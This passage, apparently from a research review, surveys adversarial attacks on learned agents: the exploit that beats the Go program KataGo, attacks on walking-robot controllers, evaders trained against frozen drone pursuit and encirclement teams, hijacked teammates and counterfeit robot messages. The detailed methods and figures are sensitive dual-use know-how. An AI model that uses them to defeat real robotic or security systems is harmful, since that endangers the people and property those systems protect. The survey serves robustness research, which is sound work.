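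Human amateurs beat the adversary at Go, and KataGo would easily beat any of those amateurs. This is stronger evidence than the blinding test that the adversary does not beat KataGo by being the better player. The activations are also more informative here. The researchers compared a position containing a ring with one that was identical except for a single stone that broke the ring. The network's responses were similar up to its 25th layer and then differed sharply in a few channels of the 26th, so the error seems to arise in a specific part of the network.

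### Victims the adversary never met

An attacker may not be able to practise against the system it wants to beat. Wang and colleagues tested their ring-building adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman Go programs. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but the adversary was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves, and the predictions were often wrong.

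People did much better with the same idea. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the adversary's games and then played the strategy without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, whose operators had nothing to do with the research. He also won after giving it a nine-stone handicap, an advantage with which a human professional would be almost certain to beat anyone. Other players have since used the strategy against Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. An attacker could therefore learn a weakness from an open program and exploit it by hand in a closed one.

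The weakness also persisted through much of KataGo's training. The adversary that beat the latest version also beat one from about a quarter of the way through training, though it did poorly against an even earlier one. A manufacturer that updates a policy by continuing the same training may leave a similar weakness in place.

In the box-loading task, Lim and Soh tested each robot against adversaries trained on the others. One robot's average score dropped by 6.05 points, more than the maximum score, against an adversary trained only on a different robot. Another robot did worse against that same adversary than against the ones trained specifically to beat it. However, all five robots had learned the same task by the same method with the same partner and differed only in their random starting points, so they had more in common than drones from two manufacturers would.

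### From the Go board to robots

KataGo had weaknesses that an amateur-level opponent could exploit, even though Go is the kind of game that suits self-play best and KataGo had trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one graphics processor. A robot policy with far less training therefore deserves little trust against adversarial opponents. A good track record is also weak evidence of security, because enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019 and, as far as Wang and colleagues know, had not found these weaknesses.

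Robots may be easier to beat in some respects. Wang and colleagues note that in simulated robot contests, a small change in the victim's actions is often enough to make it lose, because a robot that leans slightly too far falls over. To beat the Go program KataGo, by contrast, the adversary has to provoke a serious mistake that even a beginner would avoid.

Other differences from Go make a robot harder to attack. In Go, a stone goes exactly where the player puts it, and both sides know where it is. An adversary that relies on an exact posture has to hold it with imperfect motors, and the victim observes it through noisy sensors. The attackers in Go could also play as many games as their budget allowed against a perfect copy of the victim. Against a robot, they would need either the real machine or a simulator accurate enough to reproduce its weakness. Only experiments on robots can show whether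 weaknesses found in simulation also exist in the hardware.

### Learned controllers for walking robots

Some of the best evidence comes from *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024), in which Shi, Zhang and colleagues attacked two controllers for ANYmal, a four-legged robot weighing about 50 kilograms. One was a simple policy for walking without seeing the terrain. The other was a recurrent policy that rarely fails in practice, which team CERBERUS had used to win the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest in real underground environments.

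A learned adversary could disturb the robot by changing the speed and turning commands sent to the controller, falsifying the robot's estimate of its own orientation, or pushing on its body. The limits for attacks on the prize-winning policy were tight, at 0.5 metres per second on commanded speed, 3 degrees on orientation and 15 newtons on the feet, roughly the weight of a 1.5-kilogram bag. No disturbance could change by more than a tenth of its maximum in a fiftieth of a second. The orientation limit was realistic, because the researchers measured errors of almost 3 degrees when the real robot walked on a flat indoor floor.

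The learned adversary attacked the simple policy with pushes alone, of up to 100 newtons in each direction. Four standard tests with constant, random or sudden pushes produced no falls in 1,000 trials. The learned adversary, with the same maximum force, made the robot fall every time because of the order and timing of its pushes.

The prize-winning policy withstood each kind of disturbance separately, but the robot fell when the adversary combined any two. In simulation the adversary also used the terrain, turning the robot towards the edge of a staircase before tipping it over.

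On the real robot, the researchers tested only false commands and false orientation readings, because they could not reproduce the pushes accurately. With orientation errors of up to 3 degrees, the robot lost its balance, and the researchers stopped the test just before it hit the ground. With errors of up to 2 degrees, it kept walking. The robot had failed at about the same threshold in simulation.

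Someone standing next to the robot could reproduce only the pushes in this attack. They would have to tamper with the robot's sensors or software to falsify its orientation, and take over its radio link or navigation system to change its commands. The pushes come closest to adversarial interaction in the sense used here, but they happened only in simulation, so the hardware test involved no such interaction. Controllers without neural networks can have a similar weakness. In simulation, a similar attack made another four-legged robot fall even though it used a conventional controller that plans each movement from a physical model.

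Shi and colleagues also tested whether people could do the same. They invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to attack the simple policy in simulation, using joysticks that controlled the pushes, the sideways speed and the turning. Each had five minutes, and three succeeded. The robot lasted between 4 and 11.5 seconds on average against those three, and 1.38 seconds against an adversary limited to similar information and reaction speed. The volunteers had little time to learn and, unlike the Go expert, no adversary's games to study.

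### Physical robots since 2024

Attacks in simulation are becoming easier to automate. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) replaces the win-or-lose reward with rewards written by a language model. The model proposes several reward formulas, an adversary trains briefly with each, a second language model picks the best, and the cycle repeats. In humanoid sumo, for example, the formulas can add a bonus for unbalancing the victim. The adversary then trains most on the moments when a bad action does the victim the most harm. The researchers report higher success rates than earlier methods. However, the adversary can see everything the victim observes, which an outsider facing a real robot usually could not.

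Tests on hardware are much rarer. The 2026 survey *Safety in Embodied AI* lists attacks on robot control and where researchers tried them. For most adversarial policies, including those of Gleave and colleagues and Ma and colleagues, it lists simulators. One exception is RedVLA (2026), which its developers tried on a real robot. It attacks models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements.

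In several physical experiments, as in the walking-robot study, the attacker tampers with the machine. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026), a small wheeled robot with a learned controller drove around an indoor track while an attacker altered the data passing from its camera to its policy. The robot left the track in all 9 runs under attack and in none of 9 runs with random noise of the same size. The attack in those runs also used the victim's internal gradients, so it was not black-box. *Keep on Going* (2025) trains an attacker that disturbs a humanoid's sensor readings and motor commands at a few well-chosen moments, to make the controller more robust.

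*EnvTrap* (2026) comes closer to interaction. Its attacker may only rearrange objects already in the room, and only before the robot starts work. The attacker may not touch the instruction, sensors or software. A small change in layout can make a normal action dangerous, and the robot may carry it out anyway because its policy does not respond to the changed consequence. The researchers demonstrated this in simulation and on real robots. Unlike an opponent, this attacker cannot adjust its behaviour during the encounter.

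People have also found weaknesses in robots by playing against them. *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (2024) describes a Google DeepMind robot that chose among pre-trained strokes and could adjust its choices to an opponent. Over their second and third games, skilled players noticed that it struggled with underspin (backward rotation). The robot returned about half of the balls with some underspin and none with a lot of it. Players who mentioned underspin in their comments were significantly more likely to have won. Some intermediate players also noticed the weakness but lacked the physical skill to exploit it, a barrier that doesn't exist in Go.

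Robots have since become much better at table tennis. According to Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper*, its robot Ace won matches against seven ranked professionals between February and April 2026, including the world number 26, Miyuu Kihara. But its opponents played only a few matches under competition rules, not the thousands of practice games an adversary uses to find weaknesses.

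Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, had a person play against a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot on a small field, with one side trying to reach a line and the other defending it. They tested five ways of training the robot, each for ten rounds as attacker and ten as defender. The human's moves were unlike anything in training. One policy, trained to keep its expected rule violations within a set limit, broke a safety rule in all ten of its attacking rounds. Another fell while chasing the human as a defender. The researchers' method reached the line in 7 of 10 attacks and held it in 7 of 10 defences. In a simulated version with two robots, they estimated exploitability as the strongest rival's share of wins minus its share of losses. This was 0.11 for their method and between 0.54 and 0.75 for the others. The rivals were policies trained to play well in general,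 so a dedicated adversary would probably have raised every figure.

Sánchez Roncero, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games*, trained a pursuing drone and an evading drone in simulation. They froze the opponents at each stage and added every new policy to a pool. They then flew the policies, without further tuning, on two real drones of about 40 grams each, in a small arena where motion-capture cameras tracked their positions. The learned behaviour carried over to the real drones across 42 flights. A conventional pursuit program never caught the learned evader in two flights, and a person steering the pursuer by hand never caught it in three. The learned pursuer caught the learned evader in all five flights between them.

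The researchers also trained each side against only its latest opponent. In simulation, those policies did worse against older opponents, as if they had forgotten how to handle them. The researchers scored each method by the lower of its success rates as pursuer and as evader. Training against only the latest opponent averaged 0.27, compared with 0.59 for the best method that used the pool. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues trained their evaders to cope with many pursuers, so an evader trained against a single pursuer might do better against that pursuer than theirs did.

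## Evaders trained against frozen drone swarms and encirclement teams

An attacker can learn more from a frozen team of pursuers than from a single robot, because it can study how the drones divide the work and respond to one another as well as how each one flies.

### What pursuers have to coordinate

A pursuit succeeds when one pursuer gets close enough to the evader. Encirclement is harder, because several pursuers have to surround the evader and close its escape routes. Zhang, Zhao and Ren (2025), in *TERL*, define encirclement exactly for robots that move on a flat surface. Draw a line from the evader to each pursuer within a set radius, and let φ stand for the angles between neighbouring lines. The evader counts as encircled if the radius contains at least three pursuers and

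max φ ≤ 180° and max φ ≤ 3 × min φ

Three evenly spaced pursuers leave gaps of 120° and easily meet the condition. Gaps of 170°, 140° and 50° fail it because 170 is more than three times 50. Gaps of 180°, 90° and 90° pass, although the 180° gap leaves half of the plane around the evader open.

If there is more than one evader, each pursuer has to pick a target, and too many may pick the same one. Zhang and colleagues discourage this with a training penalty whenever five or more pursuers gather around one evader. Pursuers also have to avoid each other while converging on the same spot. In the largest simulations, with 72 to 80 pursuers, 3% collided with a teammate or an obstacle. When the researchers removed the part of the network that relates a pursuer to its neighbours, its targets and the obstacles, 75% collided.

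An evader can exploit any of these decisions if the team always makes it the same way. For example, if pursuers always chase the nearest evader, two evaders can make them swap targets by crossing paths, and the pursuers may get in each other's way.

A pursuer also has to aim ahead of its target, which commits it to a course. In five flights that Sánchez Roncero and colleagues examined, their learned pursuing drone headed more closely toward where the evader would be in 0.3 seconds at constant velocity than toward the evader's current position. A quadrotor has to tilt before it can change direction, so an evader that learns how far ahead the pursuer aims could turn just after the pursuer commits.

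Gaps can open when several pursuers react alike. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gavin and Bronz, 2026) gives every pursuer a copy of the same network, which is a common design. Copies in similar positions will tend to make similar moves, so a feint that draws one pursuer to the left may also draw its neighbour and leave the right side open.

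Encircling robots can also leave gaps when they agree too little. In *Task-Oriented Formation Decision via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a policy that arranges defending robots in an arc and then closes it around a group of attackers. Neighbouring defenders normally exchange estimates of the arc's shape until they agree. Without this exchange, the estimates drifted apart, the arc lost its shape, and attackers could escape through the gaps. When the researchers instead hid the attackers' velocities, the arc held together but reacted too early.

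An evader can exploit its pursuers' safety rules. Gavin and Bronz found that evaders quickly learned to fly close to the walls of the simulated arena, because the pursuers avoided the walls. The researchers then penalised the evader for entering a wide strip along each wall, which confined it to a space of 12 × 12 × 6 metres in an arena of 32 × 32 × 16 metres, about 5% of the volume. This suited their aim of training agile flight in open space, but a real intruder could still use the walls.

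### Training evaders that see only part of the team

Ma and colleagues designed SUB-PLAY to attack a team with frozen policies, such as drones or legged robots that encircle a target. The attacker knows how many pursuers there are, but its evaders may see only some of them at any moment.

This partial view makes ordinary victim-play unreliable. An evader that sees three pursuers at one moment and none at the next needs quite different behaviour each time, and a single network trained on both situations may fluctuate or settle on a mediocre policy. SUB-PLAY therefore splits the problem into subgames by the number of pursuers in view. N pursuers give N + 1 subgames, so an evader facing three pursuers has four subpolicies, one each for seeing none, one, two and three of them.

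Splitting the problem creates a shortage of data, because some cases hardly ever occur. In one of the researchers' measurements with three pursuers, evaders saw all three 65% of the time and none of them 4% of the time. If each pursuer is visible with probability μ, independently of the others, the share of time spent in case k is

OR_k = C(N, k) · μ^k · (1 − μ)^(N − k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k pursuers out of N. With three pursuers and μ = 0.75, the shares are 1.6%, 14.1%, 42.2% and 42.2% for k = 0, 1, 2 and 3. The subpolicy for seeing no pursuers would get almost nothing to learn from.

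SUB-PLAY deals with this by sharing experience between cases. Each step of practice goes into the store of its own case, and may also go into the others. The probability of copying a step from case j to case k is

(λ − OR_k + σ)^(|j − k| / √(N + 1))

limited to the range from 0 to 1. Here σ is the standard deviation of the shares, and λ is a constant that the researchers set to 0.5. (If a case takes up more than λ of the time, σ alone replaces the bracket.) Rare cases therefore receive more copies, and they receive more from similar cases than from dissimilar ones. In the example above, σ is about 0.18. A step with one pursuer in view has a probability of 0.81 of also going to the "none in view" store, and a step with three in view has a probability of 0.54. In the other direction, a step with no pursuers in view reaches the "three in view" store with a probability of only 0.13.

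An attacker who does not know μ can count how often each case occurs. If visibility depends on distance, the counts shift as the evaders' behaviour changes. In one run, the share of time with no pursuer in view rose from 3% to 14% during training, while the share with all three in view fell from 57% to 35%. SUB-PLAY tracks these changes with a running average.

Each subpolicy then trains by ordinary reinforcement learning on its own store. Performance can fluctuate during training, so the attacker tests new versions and keeps only the best one for each case. In an actual attack, each evader uses a hand-written switch that counts the pursuers it can see and selects the subpolicy for that number.

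### What the attack did to the pursuers

The researchers tested SUB-PLAY in two simple two-dimensional worlds released by OpenAI. In Predator-prey, slower pursuers try to touch faster evaders among obstacles. World Communication adds food that evaders are rewarded for approaching, a forest that hides agents inside it, and a lead pursuer that sees everyone and can send messages to its teammates. Although encirclement motivated the work, pursuers in both worlds only have to touch an evader, not surround it.

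The experiments tested one, two or three evaders against three pursuers, and two or four evaders against two pursuers. The pursuers learned through self-play for 2.5 million steps, using either DDPG, which trained each robot independently, or MADDPG, which used information from the whole team during training. The researchers then froze the pursuers and trained evaders against them, repeating both stages from different random starting points. Each reported result is an average over 1,000 test chases.

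SUB-PLAY reduced the pursuers' performance to 52% of the baseline on average when each pursuer was randomly hidden from the evaders part of the time. The figure was 56% when the evaders could see only up to a certain distance, and 59% in the world with the forest. "Performance" here combines the catch rate CR, the share of chases in which the pursuers catch an evader, with the average number of collisions per chase, CF:

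performance = 2 · CR · CF / (CR + CF)

The attack reduced collisions proportionally more than the catch rate. In one setting with two evaders, three pursuers trained with MADDPG and a 25% chance of each pursuer being hidden, it cut the catch rate from 90.0% to 57.9% and collisions from 12.6 to 3.1 per chase. The formula gives 58% of the baseline, while the catch rate alone is 64% of its baseline. The pursuers still caught an evader in more than half of the chases.

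The researchers also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. The table gives catch rates for two evaders against three pursuers trained with MADDPG, so a lower rate means a stronger attack.

| Evaders | Each pursuer hidden 25% of the time | Short sensor range | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written, the baseline | 90.0% | 94.2% | 83.7% |
| Trained by ordinary self-play | 92.0% | 93.6% | 70.4% |
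| Trained by plain victim-play | 78.2% | 72.8% | 71.8% |
| Subgames only | 83.0% | 76.5% | 83.5% |
| Subgames and shared experience | 61.7% | 70.0% | 68.8% |
| Subgames and keeping the best versions | 73.1% | 73.5% | 56.1% |
| All three parts | 57.9% | 56.3% | 48.9% |

Splitting the problem into subgames alone was worse than plain victim-play in every setting tested, presumably because it left the rare cases short of data. Sharing experience helped most when pursuers were randomly hidden, and keeping the best versions helped most in the forest. An attacker with less computing power can merge subgames to shorten training, but the evader is then caught more often. Against three pursuers, the average catch rate was 74% with one subgame, 64% with two, 61% with three and 59% with four, while training time rose from about 20 minutes with one subgame to 43 with four.

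SUB-PLAY was also compared with attackers that had more information. One practised against six saved versions of the pursuers from different stages of their training, and another could read the pursuers' rewards. Of 100 settings, SUB-PLAY had the lowest catch rate in 65, the method with saved versions in 22, the one that read rewards in 11 and plain victim-play in 2. Old releases of a product could therefore help an attacker even after the manufacturer has replaced them.

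Surprisingly, the attack worked even when the evaders could not see the pursuers. With two evaders and three pursuers trained with MADDPG, the pursuers caught unsighted evaders in 64% of chases, against 63% when the evaders saw everything. Both cases have only one subgame, so splitting the problem and sharing experience have no effect. Evaders trained by plain victim-play were caught more often when they saw everything (91%) than when they could not see the pursuers (67%). Ma and colleagues suggest that hiding some of the input simplifies the evaders' learning problem.

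### Outrunning the pursuers or exploiting them

Recordings of the chases help explain how an evader can escape without seeing its pursuers. The evaders fled at top speed in different directions to the edge of the map, stayed there and tried to get round any pursuers and obstacles. Much of this can be done without seeing the pursuers, but it requires speed, and the evaders in these environments are faster than the pursuers.

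Speed is not a complete explanation, though. The self-play evaders in the table had the same speed advantage, and in two of the three settings the pursuers caught them about as often as they caught the hand-written ones. Only practice against these particular pursuers brought a large improvement in all three settings. Self-play may have produced poor evaders, but another test also suggests that the attack was specific to the pursuers it was trained against.

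In that test, the trained evaders faced hand-written pursuers instead of the learned ones. These pursuers had a higher catch rate against the SUB-PLAY evaders than against the baseline evaders in all five settings, for example 31% versus 26% in one and 44% versus 30% in the forest. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the trained evaders always moving at top speed, which makes them more likely to run into something. The evaders seem to have specialised in one opponent, like the program that beats KataGo but loses to amateurs.

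The learned pursuers' vulnerability is not a reason to go back to hand-written ones, because even under attack they caught more evaders. In the first setting they caught 58%, against 31% for the hand-written pursuers, but in the forest the difference was only five percentage points.

The learned pursuers' network activations also looked very different when they faced adversarial evaders, but the humanoid experiments showed that unfamiliar activations alone do not explain a defeat. The blinding test would be harder to interpret here because pursuers need to see the evader to chase it.

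The baseline also makes the attack look more effective than it is. The hand-written evaders moved at a fixed speed in a fixed direction and changed direction at random after a collision. Learned pursuers should catch them easily, and any competent evader should do better. Plain victim-play is a fairer comparison. In the first column of the table, the catch rate fell from 78% with plain victim-play to 58% with SUB-PLAY, and only this drop is due to the new method. Neither comparison shows how far the pursuers were from ideal play.

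The physics is very simple too. Pursuers hit the baseline evaders 12.6 times per chase in the first setting, but a single collision could bring down a real drone. The simulated worlds are two-dimensional and have nothing like the delay before a quadrotor can change direction. In the formal model of the attack, the pursuers also see the whole situation, while the evaders see only part of it. Real pursuers have limited sensors, which could make them easier to escape.

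Finally, the evaders needed many encounters to learn the attack. They converged in about 20,000 steps, compared with about 700,000 for the pursuers, and their training took 2.39% as long. With MADDPG, this meant 46 minutes instead of 32 hours. The pursuers trained in chases of 25 steps. If the evaders' chases were as long, they had 800 of them, which would take about 15 years at one encounter a week. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the attack depends on repeated encounters and plan to try learning from recorded ones instead. None of the three defences they tested fully stopped the attack.

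Escaping is easier than getting past the pursuers to a goal. In World Communication, the trained evaders ignored the food, although it carried a reward, and concentrated on keeping away from the pursuers. This behavior would suit a drone that only has to avoid capture, but not one that has to reach a guarded building.

### Making pursuers collide

In *Learning Cooperative Strategies for Drone Swarms using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Llanes, Williams and colleagues trained a team of evader drones to reach a goal and almost stop there while an equal number of more powerful pursuers defended it. A single evader has little chance against a single pursuer. The team received a reward for every evader that reached the goal and a smaller one whenever two pursuers collided.

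The pursuers did not learn. They followed one of two fixed rules, and each received only the position and velocity of its assigned target, with no information about its teammates. In the simpler rule, pure pursuit, the pursuer accelerates towards its target and tries to match its velocity. The other rule is a version of proportional navigation, a method used to guide missiles. The pursuer accelerates to stop the direction to its target from rotating, because two objects that approach each other along a constant direction will meet. With gravity left out, the commanded acceleration is

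a = 5 · (V × Ω) + 1 · a⊥

where V is the target's velocity relative to the pursuer, Ω is the rate at which the line between them rotates, and a⊥ is the target's own acceleration across that line. The last term is meant to help the pursuer follow a manoeuvring target. It also gives the target some control over the pursuer. If the evader accelerates upwards across the line at 2 metres per second squared, the rule adds the same upward acceleration to the pursuer's command.

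Llanes and colleagues observed that the evaders learned to use vertical movement to lead the pursuers and seemed to exploit the acceleration term. In two-against-two contests, the evaders focused on making both pursuers collide quickly. In four-against-four contests, they gathered in small groups and circled the pursuers until these bunched up, then made abrupt turns that the evaders could survive but the pursuers could not.

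The table gives the average share of evaders that reached the goal in simulation.

| How the evaders trained | 2 v 2, pure pursuit | 2 v 2, proportional navigation | 4 v 4, pure pursuit | 4 v 4, proportional navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without pursuers | 14% | 11% | 6% | 8% |
| Against one pursuer at a time | 23% | 9.5% | 2.8% | 7.5% |
| As a team against the full defence | 96.5% | 94% | 86% | 54% |

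With no pursuers, 95% to 99% of evaders reached the goal, and two trained evaders did almost as well against pursuers. Training against one pursuer barely helped, because the weakness exists only when there are two pursuers to bring together. A hand-designed cooperative escape method for the same kind of pursuer got 79% of evaders through in the two-against-two contest and took about four times as long.

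This is clear evidence that evaders can learn to exploit a fixed rule, but these defenders were easy to exploit because they had no way to avoid one another. In the two-against-two simulations, they also started inside a box with sides of half a metre, and the simulator counted a collision whenever they came within 20 centimetres of each other. Defenders that avoid their teammates would not be vulnerable to the same tactic, but evaders might still be able to make them give way to each other at the wrong moment.

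Other researchers design their training so that evaders have no reason to look for this kind of attack. In Gavin and Bronz's simulations, neither side earns anything when the other crashes, because the researchers wanted real pursuit and evasion. *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz, 2026), an earlier study of one pursuer and one evader, applies the same rule for the same reason. An attacker would instead reward every crash. Gavin and Bronz do make their pursuers practise more often against past evaders that caused them to crash, which may remove some weaknesses, but the evaders have no incentive to find new ones.

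### Encirclement tested against scripted evaders

Systems that learn to encircle have mostly faced opponents that do not learn. The evaders that faced TERL, whose definition of encirclement appears above, steered by a potential field, a hand-written rule that moves a robot as if pursuers and obstacles were pushing it away. They could move at up to 3.5 metres per second, against 3.0 for the pursuers, and could turn in smaller increments. TERL trained with at most 15 pursuers and 4 evaders but achieved a 100% success rate with 80 pursuers and 20 evaders.

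A scripted evader of this kind reacts to nearby threats but doesn't plan. It can't learn, for example, that the pursuers avoid gathering in groups of five or more around one evader. Evaders that flew close together might disrupt that division of labour, since any pursuer near one would also be near the others. The simulation also immobilises an evader as soon as the pursuers meet the geometric condition, so an evader with a 180° gap beside it never gets to try to leave, even though it is faster than the pursuers.

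Zhang and colleagues also ran only 20 simulations for each combination of team sizes. For the hardest one, with 28 pursuers and 14 evaders, they report a success rate of 80% in one comparison and 100% in another.

Wang, Sun and colleagues varied their opponents more. Their attackers try to enter a protected area and also follow a potential field, but the researchers changed its constants from run to run and hid them from the defenders. The attackers could fly faster than the defenders, at 2.5 metres per second against 2.0, and accelerate harder. The learned arc succeeded in at least 97% of 100 trials at each of four larger scales, up to 50 defenders against 20 attackers. It also coped with attackers that arrived in a V-shape or in two groups.

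Three earlier methods failed against the same fast attackers. Their defenders closed in before forming a continuous barrier, and the attackers widened the remaining gap and flew past. The learned arc stays open longer. According to the researchers, it succeeds because the attackers fly deeper into the arc as they try to reach the protected area, and the arc then closes behind them.

The defence's likely weakness is that it relies on the attackers' rule, which keeps pulling them towards the protected area and so into the arc. An attacker that had practised against the frozen policy could learn to stay outside, draw the arc to one side and go round the other, or send one robot in as bait. The researchers varied how strongly the attackers were pulled and how far they kept from the defenders, but always within the same formula. Good results across these variations show that the policy tolerates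 unfamiliar constants, but they are weak evidence of how it would perform against an opponent that chooses its manoeuvres by how well they work against this arc.

Training also assumed that no attacker could pass between two neighbouring defenders less than 3 metres apart. A smaller or more agile intruder might fit through narrower gaps, and if it discovers this, it can use openings that the defenders' policy treats as closed. In tests where the true limit was 90% of the assumed width, the defenders' success rate without any correction fell from 100% to 72%, and at half the width it fell to 44%. Moving the defenders closer together helped when the error was small but lowered the success rate when it was large, because the shorter arc no longer covered enough space. At half the width, this correction brought the success rate down to 3%, and adding two defenders raised it to 85%.

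The defenders also depend on radio links, because they have to agree on the shape of the arc. With a communication radius of 4 metres, the success rate fell from 73% to 43% as the share of lost messages rose from 20% to 80%. With a radius of 6 metres, it fell from 99% to 61%. Jamming the radio would go beyond adversarial interaction, but attackers might disrupt communication to a lesser degree by manoeuvring so that the defenders spread out.

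Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *AgilePE* that training drones against scripted opponents typically produces brittle behaviour that generalises poorly to new tactics. They and Gavin and Bronz therefore train pursuers against evaders that are also learning.

### Which results flew

The results for SUB-PLAY, TERL and the net-carrying pursuers come from simulation. The learned arc was also tested on hardware, using wheeled robots rather than drones. Seven defending and three attacking TurtleBot3s, which are small research and teaching robots, drove on a 4-by-5-metre floor. The defenders' top speed was 15 centimetres per second and the attackers' was 20. The attackers followed their script, and the defenders surrounded them and moved them to the designated area.

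Llanes and colleagues tested their evaders on real drones. Two evading Crazyflies, quadrotors small enough to fly indoors, faced two pursuing Crazyflies that used proportional navigation. The evaders first flew past the pursuers, then led them into a collision and went on to the goal. In simulation, the evaders had not needed to pass the pursuers first.

In the hardware test, the researchers counted a collision whenever the two pursuers came within 50 centimetres of each other, up from 20 in the simulations. Based on the listed starting positions, the pursuers began about 79 centimetres apart, so the evaders had to bring them about 30 centimetres closer together, and the pursuers did not have to touch. Motor limits also kept the drones below 1 metre per second. The researchers describe one flight and give no success rate, so the test shows that the manoeuvre works outside the simulator but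 not how reliably.

In other flights, only one side used real drones. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues mention an earlier study in which several real pursuers, limited to 1 metre per second, chased a virtual evader whose behaviour was not learned. They add that Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz flew a real pursuer against a virtual evader. A virtual evader can't collide with anything or disturb the air around the pursuer, and its motors never respond late.

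Tang, Chen and colleagues flew one pursuer drone against one evader, both using policies taken directly from simulation. The pursuer has to keep the evader within a forward cone of view while closing the distance. The evader is rewarded for leaving the cone, so it learns to escape by getting out of sight as well as by speed. The researchers report that the drones developed baiting, dodging and counter-pursuit during training. A trained adversary might use similar tactics against a frozen pursuer with a forward-facing camera, although here both policies were trained together.

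None of these flights pitted a frozen, learned team against evaders trained to beat it. The Crazyflie contest came closest, but its pursuers followed hand-written rules. Its drones also received exact positions from motion-capture cameras, which would be unavailable outdoors. Even so, Llanes and colleagues found that the radio was the main obstacle, because it delayed commands and could carry only limited data. The experiment ran best with a separate radio for each team.

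## Attacks from inside or alongside a cooperating swarm

Someone other than the evader could also attack a pursuit team by taking over one of the pursuers, altering the messages between them, or flying a drone nearby that seems unrelated to the chase. The uncompromised pursuers would still follow policies they learned among reliable teammates, genuine messages and harmless bystanders.

### Why frozen teammates keep trusting

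A Byzantine member of a team is one that may do anything, whether because of a fault or an attack. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) describes a hidden group of members that sees the team's planned actions and can change its own before the team carries them out. For example, if four drones plan to close in on a target from four sides and one turns away, the other three still follow the plan, leaving one side open.

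Learned teams usually have no defence against this because their training never required one. Teammates that share a reward gain nothing by misleading each other, so a policy that relies on them gets more reward than one that hesitates. Once the weights are frozen, the team can't learn from experience that a member is unreliable. A policy with memory might react during a flight, but probably only if its training included unreliable teammates.

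Imani and Lan (2026), in *AI-Against-AI Conflict in Distributed Tactical Autonomy*, a position paper without experiments, point out that decentralised teams tolerate noisy sensors and lost messages by design, which can also help an attacker. The attacker can keep its interference within that tolerance and time it for a critical moment, such as when one robot hands a task to another. Each robot then acts sensibly on its own information, but the team leaves a gap or does the same job twice, and no component shows a fault.

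### One member that steers the others

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, trained an attacker that controls one member of a team and uses only the moves available to that member. The attacker can't alter what its teammates observe, doesn't know their weights or rewards, and doesn't choose which member it controls. It trains in a simulator, where it can see the whole situation. Its policy is then frozen too, and it acts only on its own observations. An attacker could get into this position by hijacking a robot or joining a system that is open to newcomers, such as road traffic.

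Because the teammates' policies are fixed, the attacker has the same one-sided learning problem as in victim-play. The method of Gleave and colleagues would reward it only for the team's failure. Li and colleagues add a reward for pushing each teammate towards a particular bad action:

reward = r + λ · I

Here r is the attacker's payoff from the team's failure, I measures the attacker's influence on its teammates, and λ sets the balance between the two.

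To calculate I, the attacker trains a network to predict each teammate's next action from the current situation and everyone's current actions. It averages the prediction over the actions that its own policy might have chosen. The result, p_i(a), is the probability that teammate i will take action a. If the teammates choose from a fixed list of actions,

I = − Σ_i Σ_a |p_i(a) − target_i(a)|

where target_i(a) is 1 for the action that the attacker wants from teammate i and 0 for every other action. A teammate with a probability of 0.3 of taking its target action contributes −1.4, and one with a probability of 0.8 contributes −0.4.

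A second learning agent, the "targeted adversarial oracle", sees the whole situation, picks a target action for each teammate at every step, and learns by trial and error which combinations hurt the team. Without it, the attacker might only make its teammates behave unusually, which is often harmless. The oracle is needed only during training.

The averaging step also keeps the attacker from being rewarded for fitting in with its teammates, which does no damage. Fitting in raises mutual information, a common measure of influence, because it makes one agent's actions a better predictor of another's. When Li and colleagues put this effect back into their measure, the attack became weaker, and in one task it did worse than the method of Gleave and colleagues.

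The researchers tested the attack on six battles in the game StarCraft II and on six tasks in which several agents each control some of the joints of one simulated robot. The attack was more effective than four earlier methods in 10 of the 12 tasks. In a battle of 10 marines against 11, the attacker's movements split its teammates into two groups. One group met the enemy before the other arrived, and the marines spread their fire over many targets instead of concentrating it.

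The researchers also tested each attack ten times on ten e-puck2 robots, small wheeled machines that had learned in simulation to gather in one place. Unlike the drone flights, this trial pitted a trained adversary against a frozen, learned team on real hardware. The new method's average score, based on the distances between the robots, was 5.43 points higher than that of the best earlier method, a statistically significant difference. In the final positions that the researchers photographed, one of the attacker's nine teammates had joined it instead of the main group. No earlier method had achieved this, but one robot is far short of the majority that the method's name suggests.

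Any team may do worse after losing a member, even if nobody is steering the rest. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) raised this objection in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* and found that having one member act at random was enough to severely raise the failure rate. A randomly acting member would therefore be a better baseline than another learned attack. This objection applies less to the robot trial, because a robot that follows the attacker has clearly reacted to it. But in the StarCraft battles, a side that is already outnumbered may lose simply because one of its units isn't helping.

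### Counterfeit messages

Some robot teams learn to communicate in short strings of bits whose meaning develops during training. *Hijacking Robot Teams Through Adversarial Communication* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker that sits between sender and receiver and flips some of the bits. It needs recordings of what the robots observed, sent and did, which the researchers assume it gets through malware or an insecure network. It doesn't need the robots' policy weights or rewards, and it never practises against the team, so the owner has no odd encounters to notice. Fixed policies help this attacker because old recordings still match the team's behaviour.

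The attacker first trains a surrogate for each robot, a network that imitates the robot by predicting its action from its observation and the messages it received. The attacker also has to estimate what would harm the team. A trained team mostly does what earns it reward, so the attacker treats unlikely actions as harmful ones:
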